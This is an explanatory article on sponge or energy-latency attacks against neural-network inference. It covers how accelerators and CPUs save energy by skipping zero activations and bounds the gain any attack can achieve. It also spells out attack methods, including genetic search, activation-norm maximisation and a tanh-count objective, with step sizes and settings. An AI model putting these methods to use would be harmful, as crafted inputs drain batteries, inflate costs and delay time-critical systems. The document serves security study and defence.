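# Activity ratio, sparsity and dense-versus-sparse operations as attack surfaces for the energy use of neural inference

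## Where the energy of inference goes and what an attacker can change

Inference means running a trained neural network on new data, for example to label a photograph. Every run uses electricity, and engineers have reduced the amount partly with chips and programs that skip unnecessary work, especially multiplications by zero. How much work a chip can skip depends on the numbers it processes. An attacker who controls those numbers, by choosing the input or tampering with the network beforehand, can make the chip skip less work and use more energy, though the answer may well stay the same.

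Two groups described attacks of this kind at about the same time. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, altered images slightly so that fewer activations in an image-recognition network were zero. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that use as much energy or time as possible, and their name for such inputs is now in common use. They started from the observation, which they call the energy gap, that two inputs of the same size can make the same network use quite different amounts of energy.

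### What a forward pass consists of

One run from input to output is a forward pass, and it goes layer by layer. In the simplest kind of layer, which Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, describe for engineers new to the field, a list of numbers x comes in and the layer computes

y = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, both learned in training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass through it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. The numbers also have to reach the multiplier. The chip fetches weights and inputs from memory, either from a small cache on the chip itself or from the much larger DRAM outside it, and writes the results back.

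After this arithmetic comes an activation function, a fixed rule that the network applies to each result. Without it a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula. The outputs of the rule are the network's activations, and the most common rule in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become exactly zero. Weighted sums are often negative, so a large share of activations are zero. This share, called the activation sparsity, was between 48% and 74% in the four image networks that Krithivasan and colleagues tested. Multiplying any weight by a zero activation gives zero, so a chip built for the purpose can skip the multiplication and sometimes also skip fetching the weight.

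Many newer networks do not produce such zeros. Language models of the BERT and GPT type use a smoother rule called GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Tasou and colleagues point out that GELU and the similar Swish shrink small inputs without zeroing them. The hardware also matters, because filling in zeros adds operations only where those zeros would have been skipped. Ordinary dense routines on GPUs generally do not skip zeros scattered among the activations, a caveat that *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies to this whole family of attacks.

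### The energy equation

Shumailov and colleagues start from the standard formula for the energy of a digital circuit:

E = (P_static + αCV²f) · t

- E is the energy of the inference and t the time it takes.
- P_static is the power the circuit draws even when idle, because transistors leak.
- C is the capacitance of the chip, meaning how much charge its wires and transistors take up per volt.
- V is the supply voltage and f the clock frequency.
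- α is the activity ratio, the share of that capacitance that switches in a clock cycle.

The static term, P_static = Σ I_s · (e^(qV_d/kT) − 1) · V, depends on temperature. Here I_s is the reverse saturation current (the small current that leaks through a junction meant to block it), V_d is the voltage across the junction, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A hotter chip leaks more current, mostly because I_s rises steeply with temperature.

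Shumailov and colleagues identify four of these quantities that an attacker can change: temperature, frequency, activity ratio (α) and time (t). Their sponge examples target α and t directly. Frequency and temperature change only indirectly, through the chip's power management.

A small rearrangement makes the roles clearer. Frequency times time is just the number of clock cycles, N, so

E = P_static · t + αCV²N

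and frequency has dropped out of the switching term. Slowing the clock at a given voltage saves nothing on switching, and the chip leaks for longer. In practice chips lower the voltage along with the clock, which does save something, but Shumailov and colleagues still saw a net rise in energy per task when their GPU throttled itself to cool down, because the task then ran for so much longer. The attacker is left with two main levers, more cycles and more switching per cycle. Some accelerators jump over zeros and so save cycles, while others merely hold the multiplier still for a cycle and save only switching. On a chip of the latter sort an attack can raise the energy without making anything slower.

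### Activity ratio, activation density and operation count

Three quantities are easily confused in discussions of these attacks. The activity ratio concerns bits that flip. Activation density is the share of activations that are nonzero, or one minus the sparsity. The operation count is the number of multiplications and additions the chip actually performs.

In this example, a chip receives one activation per clock cycle over a four-wire bus and multiplies each by a weight. The bus starts at 0000, and 8 is 1000 in binary. Over four cycles, the four wires have 16 opportunities to flip, and the fraction of these in which a wire does flip can stand in for α. The table shows the flips for a chip that sends every value, including zeros.

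| Activations, in order | Density | Wire flips | Multiplications without skipping | Multiplications with zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 2 of 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0 | 1/2 | 4 of 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 1 of 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0, sent twice | 1/2 | 4 of 32 | 8 | 4 |

Shuffling the order of the values doubles the activity ratio and changes nothing else. Replacing the zeros with eights doubles the density, but on the chip that doesn't skip zeros, the number of multiplications stays at four and the switching falls. Sending the same values twice doubles the number of multiplications but doesn't change the density or the activity ratio.

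These factors can also vary separately in real systems. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) raised a memory chip's read current by 32% by making more of its data lines toggle, while keeping the number of 1s constant. Shumailov and colleagues give an example for the operation count. A language model splits its input into tokens, and mistyping one letter of "Athazagoraphobia" increases the number of tokens from four to seven, although the word still has 16 characters. The model then has to do more work, whatever the share of zeros inside it.

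Shumailov and colleagues treat α and t as tightly linked to the number of operations and memory accesses. This is reasonable for hardware that skips zeros, because each new non-zero value requires another multiplication, which either takes another cycle or adds switching within the same one. A GPU running dense operations multiplies zeros too, so extra non-zero values do not increase the number of operations. An experiment that reports only a rise in density therefore does not show a rise in energy.

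### Why a memory access outweighs a multiplication

To estimate energy use on a special-purpose chip, Shumailov and colleagues wrote a simulator that counts operations and DRAM accesses and assigns an energy value to each. The values come from measurements that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. Accessing a 32-bit value in DRAM takes 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a floating-point multiplication takes 3.7, so one access uses as much energy as 527 multiplications.

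If every weight in the layer with a million weights is stored in DRAM and used once per input, the multiplications take 3.7 microjoules and the fetches take 1,950. When half the activations are zero, a chip that skips only the multiplications by zero saves 1.85 microjoules, about 0.1% of the total. Each zero activation also makes a whole column of W unnecessary for that input, so a chip that skips fetching those columns as well saves half the total energy. An attacker who makes all the zero activations nonzero therefore doubles the layer's energy use on the second chip but raises it by only about 0.1% on the first.

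The ratio of 527 is probably too high. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, restate the Horowitz numbers as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a *64-bit* off-chip access. The midpoint of that range is 1,950, so the sponge paper seems to have used the energy of a 64-bit access for a 32-bit value. If the chip uses both halves of each access, the energy per value halves and the ratio drops to about 264. A cache read takes far less energy, 10 to 100 picojoules, or roughly as much as 3 to 27 multiplications.

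Newer hardware uses less energy for both arithmetic and memory access, but memory access still uses far more. Lee and Bruck give 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point operation at 7 nanometres and 250 to 450 picojoules for an access to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside the processor in AI accelerators. Olgun and colleagues model reads from the latest generation, HBM4, at 6.24 to 6.73 picojoules per bit. Reading a 32-bit value therefore takes 200 to 215 picojoules, about 150 to 165 times the energy of the 7-nanometre operation. Olgun and colleagues also measured Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, whose memory drew up to 248 watts of the 700-watt power budget while delivering about 4.52 terabytes a second.

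These comparisons are between one memory access and one multiplication, but a chip may use a fetched value many times. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements at 65 nanometres in which one DRAM access uses about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication plus the addition that follows it), and one access to on-chip memory about as much as six. If the chip uses each fetched value more times than that, arithmetic takes more energy than memory access. This can easily happen in the convolutional layers of image networks, which slide a small filter across the picture. A 3-by-3 filter on an image of 224 by 224 pixels uses each of its weights 49,284 times. If the filter stays on the chip throughout, fetching it adds almost no energy per multiplication, and skipped multiplications account for more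 of the saving. Processing a batch of inputs together has a similar effect, because a zero in one input saves no fetch if another input in the batch needs the same weight. How much a zero matters to the defender and the attacker therefore depends on the layer and on how the chip schedules its work.

### Static and dynamic sparsity

Weights can be zero as well as activations. Krithivasan and colleagues call zeros in the weights static sparsity. Engineers create them by pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero before deployment. The number and position of these zeros are then the same for every input, so an attacker cannot change them by choosing the input. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 GPU, which runs faster when two out of every four weights are zero.

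ReLU produces dynamic sparsity. Whether an activation is zero depends on the sign of a weighted sum, which depends on the input, so the number of zeros varies between inputs even without an attack. Krithivasan and colleagues found that, across 500 ordinary images, the number of zeros varied by nearly 6% in one small network, and the running time on a simulated zero-skipping accelerator varied by nearly 10%. An attacker extends this natural variation toward fewer zeros.

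When a chip exploits both static sparsity in the weights and dynamic sparsity in the activations, an attack through the input leaves the static sparsity unchanged. If half the weights and half the activations are zero, and the zeros fall independently, the chip needs to do only a quarter of the multiplications. An input that removed every zero activation would raise this to half. The attacker would need access to the weights to undo the pruning.

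### What the attacker wants

*Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), lists higher energy costs, inflated service fees, drained batteries and denial of service among attackers' aims. Overheating is another. Shumailov and colleagues heated GPUs past their throttling temperature, sometimes crashing the drivers, and cite an estimate that a 15 °C rise doubles the failure rate of components.

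These aims depend on different terms in the energy equation. Battery drain and electricity bills depend on E summed over many inferences, so even a small increase helps the attacker if they can sustain it for long enough. Meeting a deadline depends only on t. Krithivasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must notice an obstacle within about 600 milliseconds. Their simulated accelerator normally processes nearly 30 camera frames in that time, but only 21 when slowed by about 1.4 times. Heat depends on power, which is energy divided by time, so an attack that doubles the energy by doubling the running time leaves a continuously busy chip about as warm as before.

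Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which a single well-formed input of ordinary size causes extra work inside the model, unlike the floods of requests familiar from denial of service on computer networks. Limits on the rate or size of requests may therefore not catch it.

Attacks with slower aims have to go unnoticed, so they are usually required to leave predictions unchanged. Krithivasan and colleagues reason that draining a battery takes many altered inputs over a long period, during which someone may be watching the outputs. They set three conditions for success: activation sparsity must fall significantly, the network must give the altered image the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct, and the alteration must be too small to see. They drop the last condition where no human looks at the images, as in autonomous driving. An operator who monitors only accuracy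 would not notice such an attack, though one who monitors time or power might. Keeping predictions the same is optional, however, and the search that Shumailov and colleagues ran rewards higher energy use or longer running time, with no term for the prediction.

### Ways in, and how much the attacker knows

An attacker can reduce the number of zero activations through the input, the training process or the trained weights. Gu and colleagues distinguish this delivery channel from the bottleneck, the part of the computation that needs more resources, because all three channels can lead to the same loss of activation sparsity. A crafted input raises energy use only when someone submits it, while poisoned training or altered weights can raise it for every ordinary input from then on. Changing the model requires far more access, however, because the attacker must either influence training, for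 example when the victim outsources it, or be able to modify the stored parameters.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge for attacks through the input. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can compute which change to the input will remove zeros. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the system without limit and measure how long it takes or how much energy it draws. A blind attacker can do none of this and has to reuse inputs that worked on another model. They assume that none of the three attackers has physical access to the machine.

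"Black-box" has no settled meaning. The black-box attacker of Krithivasan and colleagues sees labels and confidence scores but cannot measure sparsity, and the scores don't reveal it, so inputs that raise energy use are harder to find. The attacker has to build the input on a substitute model, then query the real one to correct the label. Most published work assumes the attacker has much more access. In Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' table of attacks, 18 of the 21 entries for the inference stage assume a white-box attacker, and the survey marks only six of those 18 as transferring to other architectures.

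## How chips turn zeros into savings, and the ceiling this sets

An attacker who replaces a network's zeros with nonzero values can raise energy use only by the amount the chip was saving on those zeros, however much the attacker knows about the network. Chips save energy on zeros by keeping a multiplier idle, by skipping the operation, and by leaving zeros out of the data that travels to and from memory. Many designs combine two or more of these methods.

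### Gating a multiplier

Gating adds a small detector that checks whether an input to a multiplier is zero. If it is, the circuit holds the multiplier's previous inputs in place, so almost nothing switches, and leaves the running total unchanged. The operation still takes a clock cycle, so gating saves energy but no time.

*Eyeriss* (Chen, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes a test chip of this kind for image networks. It has 168 processing elements, each with its own multiplier and a little memory. When an incoming image value is zero, the element neither reads the filter weight nor multiplies, which cuts the power of the elements by 45%. The whole chip drew 278 milliwatts on the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and the elements accounted for 77.8% of that, or 216 milliwatts. If the 45% applies to the same run, the elements would have drawn about 393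 milliwatts without gating and the chip about 455. An attacker who removed every zero could then raise the chip's power by a factor of 1.64 at most, and the frame rate would not change.

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, credit Eyeriss with a much larger saving, a tenfold reduction in energy compared with conventional GPUs. But Eyeriss also saves energy by reusing each fetched value many times, and an attacker can't undo that by changing activations. The comparison with GPUs is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack that removes zeros could increase energy use.

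### Skipping the operation

To save time as well as energy, a chip has to give the multiplier another operation in the cycle that the zero would have taken. This is hard because accelerators get much of their speed from hundreds of multipliers working in step.

Albericio, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *Cnvlutin*, first measured how much work skipping zeros could save. They ran 1,000 photographs through six image-recognition networks and found that, on average, 44% of the activations entering multiplications in the convolutional layers were zero, which made those operations what they call ineffectual. The figure ranged from 37% to 50% between networks and varied little between photographs, but the positions of the zeros changed from one photograph to another. No unit was zero for every photograph, and only 0.6% of units were zero with 99% probability, so engineers could not remove the useless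 operations in advance.

Their starting point was DaDianNao, an existing accelerator design that feeds activations to its multipliers through 16 lanes in lock-step. If one lane holds a zero and its neighbour doesn't, both take the full cycle. Cnvlutin lets the lanes move independently:

1. When a layer finishes, an encoder takes its outputs in groups of 16 and drops the zeros. To each remaining value it attaches a 4-bit offset, which records where in the group the value stood. The sequence 1, 0, 0, 3 becomes 1 with offset 0 and 3 with offset 3.
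2. In the next layer, each lane takes one non-zero value per cycle and uses the offset to find the weights that belong to it.
3. The multipliers and adders then work as before, and the sums come out the same.
4. A lane that runs out of values waits until the other lanes have finished the same patch of the image.

Because the lanes wait for each other in the last step, the arrangement of the zeros matters as well as their number. Suppose two lanes receive four values each, and half of the eight values are zero. If each lane has two non-zero values, the patch takes two cycles. If all four are in one lane, it takes four cycles, the same as with no zeros. An input could in principle slow such a chip by bunching the non-zero values together, without changing the density.

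In simulation, Cnvlutin ran 1.37 times as fast as DaDianNao on average, and between 1.24 and 1.55 times as fast on individual networks. If running time had fallen in proportion to the zeros, the average speedup would have been 1/(1 − 0.44), or 1.79. Part of the gap comes from idle lanes, and part comes from the first layer, which works on the raw image. Cnvlutin does not accelerate that layer, which took 21% of DaDianNao's running time on average.

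Cnvlutin cut energy use by about a third, although Cinà and colleagues write that it halved it. Albericio and colleagues report 7% lower power and a 1.37× speedup, which puts energy at 0.93/1.37, or 0.68, of the baseline. The confusion may come from the original Cnvlutin paper, which reports improvements of 1.47× in energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time) and 2.01× in energy multiplied by the square of running time. The power and speed figures imply 1.47× for energy alone and 2.02× for energy-delay product, so the paper seems to have mislabelled both results.

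### Compressing zeros in memory traffic

A chip that leaves zeros out of its memory traffic has to record where they were. Eyeriss uses run-length coding, which stores the number of zeros between non-zero values and halves its average traffic in image data. Other formats make different trade-offs. *Sparsity-Aware Hardware* (Shi, Kneip and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones and calculates the densities at which they start to give a net saving.

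The simplest format is a bitmask, which spends one bit on every value to mark it as zero or not and then lists the non-zero values. If each value takes b bits and a share d of them is non-zero, the traffic relative to uncompressed data is

d + 1/b

A coordinate format spends nothing on the zeros but attaches i extra bits to each non-zero value to give its position, so the relative traffic is

d · (1 + i/b)

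With 8-bit values, the bitmask saves traffic at any density below 7/8. Shi and colleagues assume that a coordinate takes twice as much space as the value it locates, so a coordinate format saves traffic only when fewer than a third of the values are non-zero. At a density of 0.45, the bitmask cuts traffic to 0.575 times the original, while coordinates raise it to 1.35 times. An attack that pushed the density to 0.70 would raise the bitmask traffic to 0.825 times the original.

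Cnvlutin gives up all of this saving so that its lanes can find each group of 16 activations quickly. It pads each group and leaves it in its original place in memory, and the offsets make the activation memory 25% larger.

### Doing everything at once

In *SCNN*, Parashar, Rhu and colleagues (2017) designed and simulated a chip, also called SCNN, that keeps both weights and activations compressed almost all the way to the multipliers. It fetches a few non-zero weights and a few non-zero activations, then multiplies each fetched weight by each fetched activation. In a convolution, every one of these products is part of some output value, but the products come out in scattered order, so the chip needs a switching network to send each one to the right running total.

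On three pruned image networks, SCNN was on average 2.7 times as fast as a dense accelerator with the same number of multipliers, and used 2.3 times less energy. Parashar and colleagues also simulated the dense accelerator with two additions, gating and compression of the activations it sends to DRAM. This version was no faster than the plain one but used 2.0 times less energy. These simple additions therefore achieved most of the energy saving, and SCNN's more elaborate redesign mainly increased speed.

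The redesign makes the chip larger and can make it slower and less energy-efficient when there are few zeros to skip. SCNN takes up 7.9 square millimetres against 5.9 for the dense chip, although it has half the activation memory. When Parashar and colleagues varied the density of weights and activations together, SCNN at full density reached only 79% of the dense chip's speed and used notably more energy. It used less energy than the plain dense chip once both densities fell below about 83%, and less than the dense chip with gating and compression below about 60%. Uneven work also reduced SCNN's performance. In the last layers of GoogLeNet, one of the three networks tested, each processing element had so few non-zero values to combine that fewer than 20% of the multipliers were busy on average.

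Shi and colleagues reach a similar break-even point in a model of speed. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, hardware that skips scattered zeros is faster than a dense design only if the density is below about 60%. When memory is the bottleneck and the chip stores coordinates, the density must be below 33%. They find the dense design faster across the whole range of activation sparsity typical of mainstream image networks. They assume the bulky coordinate format, and a bitmask would do better, but the result helps explain why zero-skipping hardware has been more common in research than in products.

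### Zeros on a CPU

Small devices such as wearables may have only an ordinary processor core and no accelerator. Software can still exploit pruned weights there, because they need converting to a compact format only once, before deployment. Activations change with every input, so the program would have to convert them during the run. In *SparCE*, Sen, Jain and colleagues (2017) tried this on AlexNet's third convolutional layer, which ran 2.78 times slower as a result.

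SparCE is a proposed hardware extension to an ARM processor, tested in simulation. It records which registers (the core's small working stores) contain zero, and a second table lists the stretches of the program that become unnecessary when a given register is zero. Before fetching the next instruction, the core checks both and jumps past any stretch it can skip. The skipped instructions never enter the processor, so they use no energy or time.

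Processors usually speed up this sort of arithmetic with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several values at once. A core can skip a vector instruction only if the work in every lane is redundant. Sen and colleagues' SparCE gives all four lanes the same activation and four different weights, so a single zero activation makes the whole instruction redundant. The savings are still smaller than on a simple core without vector instructions, where SparCE cut the running time of whole applications by 19% to 31% and their energy use by 16.9% to 28.7%. On a core with vector instructions and an optimised mathematics library, it cut running time by 8% to 15% and energy use by 6.1% to 13.2%.

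About 36% of AlexNet's multiplications were redundant. On the simple core, the computations that zeros could shorten made up 83.6% of the running time, so the best possible reduction was about 30%, and SparCE achieved 22.3%. On the vector core, the optimised library had already made the multiplications faster, but copying data and other overheads took as long as before. The computations that zeros could shorten therefore made up only about 44% of the running time, which lowered the best possible reduction to about 16%, and SparCE achieved 12%. An attacker who removes the zeros can cancel only these savings, so the attack has less effect on the faster vector core.

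### Why dense GPU routines don't skip scattered zeros

The difficulty with vector instructions is far worse on a GPU. A GPU typically runs each instruction on a group of 32 threads at once, and its matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. If 55% of activations are zero and the zeros fall independently, the chance that four neighbouring activations are all zero is about 9%, and for 32 it is about five in a billion. Checking for zeros would therefore add time to every step and almost never let the GPU skip any work.

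The program could gather the non-zero values first, but it would then have to build an index, move the data and balance the work, all to avoid perhaps half the multiplications. Albericio and colleagues note that earlier routines for sparse matrices, on GPUs and other hardware, mostly dealt with matrices that were around 99% zeros. With 40% to 50% zeros, multiplying everything is usually quicker, although the power this draws can still depend somewhat on the values.

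Nvidia's GPUs have hardware that can skip zeros in the weights if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. In the 2:4 format, which Nvidia introduced with its Ampere generation, at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero. The chip stores those two weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching activations. Every group requires the same amount of work, so no lane has to wait for another. For 8-bit values, Shi and colleagues put the storage overhead of the positions at 25%, compared with 200% for general coordinates.

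An attacker who controls only the input cannot remove these savings, because the pattern is fixed and the chip multiplies the selected activations whether or not they are zero. Making all the activations non-zero changes neither the number of multiplications nor the number of weights fetched.

### What commercial hardware does now

Support for input-dependent zeros is still limited. In a 2025 survey covering CPUs and GPUs, Tasou and colleagues judge that the potential of sparsity remains largely untapped in production systems, partly because the gains are hard to predict or guarantee. Most attack papers target research designs. Cnvlutin, SCNN and SparCE were simulations, and Eyeriss was a test chip.

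Nvidia's Rubin GPU brings activation sparsity into a commercial data-centre chip. ServeTheHome's coverage of the 2026 Hot Chips conference describes the chip's adaptive sparsity feature, which skips near-zero values in a 2:4 format throughout the transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. Nvidia says most models can use it unchanged. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* adds that the chip can store intermediate attention data, which depend on the input, in this format. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that 2:4 sparsity on Nvidia hardware applies only to weights.

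Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on what the chip does when more than two values in a group of four are large. If it always keeps two and drops the others, every input takes the same amount of work, so a hostile input could harm accuracy but not raise energy use much. If it reverts to dense arithmetic for such groups, an attacker could try to produce more of them. The possible loss in speed looks modest. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's peak rate in Nvidia's 4-bit number format as 50 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for inference "with sparsity" and 35 for training. If sparsity accounts for the whole difference, losing it would slow inference by a factor of at most 1.43.

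Systems that don't use standard dense routines can also exploit activation sparsity. Neuromorphic chips compute only when a unit fires, and specialised software for language models can skip the weights of inactive units.

### The ceiling

These designs save very different amounts, but one formula covers the most that an attack on activation density can do to any of them. Take as the reference the energy that the same chip would use if no activation were zero, and call this the dense energy. Some of it goes on things that zeros do not affect, such as leakage, control circuits and the first layer's work on the raw image. The remaining share, g, shrinks in proportion to the activation density d. The energy of an inference relative to the dense energy is then

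E(d) / E(1) = (1 − g) + g·d

An attack that raises the density from d₀ to d₁ multiplies the energy by

[(1 − g) + g·d₁] / [(1 − g) + g·d₀]

Density can't exceed 1, so the numerator can't exceed 1 either. However good the attack, the increase is therefore at most

1 / [(1 − g) + g·d₀]

Suppose that 60% of the dense energy scales with density and that an attack raises the density from 0.45 to 0.70. Relative energy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67 before the attack and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.82 after it, so the attack increases energy by a factor of 1.22. Removing every zero would increase it by a factor of 1/0.67, or 1.49.

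The same attack on chips with other values of g gives:

| Share of energy that scales with density (g) | Energy before attack, relative to dense | Energy after attack | Increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.09× | 1.20× |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.22× | 1.49× |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.45× | 1.98× |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.56× | 2.22× |

The more energy a chip saves by skipping zeros, the more its energy use can rise when an attacker removes them, so published savings give a rough estimate of the ceiling. Cnvlutin's dense counterpart used about 1.47 times as much energy, so an attacker could have raised Cnvlutin's energy use on those networks by about that factor, or slightly more because of the offsets. SparCE's savings imply ceilings of 1.20 to 1.40 on the simple core and 1.07 to 1.15 on the vector core, plus about 2% for the zero-detecting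 circuits, which draw power whether or not they find zeros. SCNN's factor of 2.3 would overstate the ceiling because part of it comes from pruned weights, which an input cannot restore. The same applies to SparCE's best results, which came from a pruned version of AlexNet.

A similar formula holds for running time, with g as the share of time that scales with density. Cnvlutin's average speed-up at 44% zeros corresponds to a g of about 0.61. The ceiling also depends on how many zeros a network has to begin with. When Krithivasan and colleagues simulated attacks on Cnvlutin, the largest slowdown was 1.59×. This is more than the design's original average speed-up, but all their networks started with more than 44% zeros.

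The straight line between the two ends is an approximation. Parashar and colleagues gave SCNN 1 megabyte of activation memory, enough to hold the compressed activations of AlexNet and GoogLeNet on the chip. Uncompressed, GoogLeNet's largest layer has 1.52 megabytes of activations. An attack that turned enough zeros into nonzero values could make the data overflow into DRAM, causing energy use to jump instead of rising steadily. The ceiling still holds if the dense energy includes those DRAM accesses. It does not apply to attacks that add operations in other ways, such as by increasing the number of tokens.

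Dense hardware, the first row of the table, is immune to this kind of attack because it uses the full amount of energy on every input. In the worked example, the chip that exploits zeros still uses less energy than the dense one, 0.82 as much, even under attack. A sparse chip uses more energy than a dense one only when its overheads exceed the remaining savings, as happened with SCNN near full density. More often, the operator's problem is planning, since a battery or cooling system designed for 0.67 of the dense energy has to handle 0.82.

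## Inputs optimised to leave fewer zeros

An attacker who controls only the input cannot reach the ceiling in practice, because a single image would have to activate units throughout a network whose filters respond to different patterns. In 2020 two groups found ways to search for images that come closer to it. Krithivasan and colleagues submitted their paper in April, and Shumailov and colleagues posted the first version of theirs in June. On image networks, Shumailov and colleagues raised simulated energy by a few percent, while Krithivasan and colleagues almost doubled the energy-delay product (EDP) in their most favourable case. Most of the difference comes from what each group simulated and how it reported the result.

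### Breeding images

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a pool of candidates and recombines the best of them:

1. The attacker starts with a pool of random images.
2. For each new image, the attacker picks two parents, A and B, and takes every pixel at random from one or the other.
3. The attacker changes some of the new image's pixels at random.
4. The network processes every image in the pool, and each image gets a score for the energy it used.
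5. The top 10% become the parents of the next round.

A white-box attacker can calculate a candidate input's score from the number of operations left after zeros are skipped, while a black-box attacker measures the energy or time the real system uses. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on text, where it makes a new candidate by joining the left part of one sentence to the right part of another.

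The networks put all the random images in the same class, and few of their units were active on these images. Changing every pixel also pushed good candidates back towards noise. Shumailov and colleagues therefore changed only 1% of the pixels at a time and kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool. They also tried rotating, transposing and rescaling images, but this helped little.

### Maximising the size of activations

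A white-box attacker can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activations, and then move all the pixels in the most useful direction. Shumailov and colleagues did this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, which they used to minimise

−Σ_l ‖a_l‖₂

Here a_l is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖a_l‖₂ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The paper uses this method only on images, because words can't change by small amounts.

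The attacker needs more nonzero activations, but the norm measures the activations' overall size. If a layer's four activations are 3, 0, 0 and 0, the norm is 3. If all four are 0.5, the norm is only 1, although a zero-skipping chip has four values to process instead of one. Maximising the norm therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that larger activations come with fewer zeros.

### Counting the activations that are not zero

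Krithivasan and colleagues aimed at the count itself. An exact count adds 1 for each non-zero activation and 0 for each zero, however large or small the value. A small change to an activation usually leaves this count unchanged, so the gradient gives the search no direction. They replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

tanh(βa) = (e^(βa) − e^(−βa)) / (e^(βa) + e^(−βa))

The constant β sets how sharply the curve rises, and they used values from 15 to 22. With β at 20, an activation of 0 counts as 0, 0.01 as 0.20, 0.05 as 0.76 and 0.1 as 0.96. Anything above 0.2 counts as practically 1, so increasing it further adds practically nothing to the score. The layer with a single activation of 3 now scores 1, and the layer with four activations of 0.5 scores 4.

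They also tried a sigmoid, but tanh reduced the final sparsity by a further 8% on average. One likely reason is that a sigmoid gives a zero activation a score of one half, so making the activation positive raises the score less.

ReLU limits both the norm and the tanh count. When a unit's weighted sum is negative, a small change to the sum leaves the output at zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient. The search therefore follows gradients only from units that are already active, and it activates others only as a side effect.

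Some zeros save more than others, so Krithivasan and colleagues gave each layer a weight W_l, equal to its share of the running time or energy on the target hardware:

E(x) = Σ_l W_l Σ_n tanh(β·a_(l,n))

where a_(l,n) is the n-th activation entering layer l for the image x. The complete objective, which the attacker minimises, is

L(x) = −E(x)/k + c·L_ce(x)

where k is the number of units in the network. L_ce, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a chosen label. It grows as the network becomes less confident in that label. The label here is the one the network gave to the original image. The constant c sets how much weight the search puts on keeping it.

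Each step moves the image a small fixed distance. If the result is too far from the original, or a pixel is outside its valid range, the algorithm brings it back within the limits. After 75 to 100 steps, it checks the label, raises c if the label has changed or lowers it if not, and can then start again. In practice, one pass with c at 0.5 was enough.

Preserving the label barely weakened the attack. On a network for handwritten digits, ignoring the label (c = 0) reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.85 but cut accuracy by 70%. With c at 0.3, sparsity still fell by a factor of 1.83, and accuracy did not fall. In the first layer of another network in the same paper, the attack moved many weighted sums from just below zero to just above it. This may explain the result, because each of these small activations requires a full multiplication but hardly affects the network's answer.

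The changes can also be very small. For the largest network, Krithivasan and colleagues allowed a total distance of 0.8 from the original image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this distance is about 0.002 per value, or half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image file. Rounding could therefore remove much of the change if an attacker had to save the image in such a file.

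### A few percent on image networks

Shumailov and colleagues tested seven networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The table compares ordinary photographs with the better of their two attacks for each network, which was the gradient search for all but DenseNet-201. The energy figures come from their simulated zero-skipping chip, and the last column gives the density of activations just after ReLU.

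| Network | Ordinary images (mJ) | Sponge images (mJ) | Increase | Density after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 3.1% | 0.596 to 0.685 |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | 164.7 | 2.6% | 0.572 to 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | 258.5 | 2.2% | 0.545 to 0.597 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | 152.6 | 3.6% | 0.523 to 0.571 |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | 288.4 | 2.2% | 0.404 to 0.435 |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | 239.8 | 2.1% | 0.487 to 0.519 |
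| MobileNetV2 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 2.9% | 0.646 to 0.692 |

The genetic search did worse. It added 0.2% on ResNet-50, and on MobileNetV2 its images used slightly less energy than ordinary photographs.

On ResNet-50, the attack raised the energy ratio (energy with zero-skipping divided by energy without it) from 0.842 to 0.863. Zero-skipping saved about 30 of the roughly 191 millijoules the chip would otherwise have used per image, and the attack cancelled 4.2 millijoules of that saving, or roughly a seventh. Even an attack that removed every zero would have raised the energy by only 19%.

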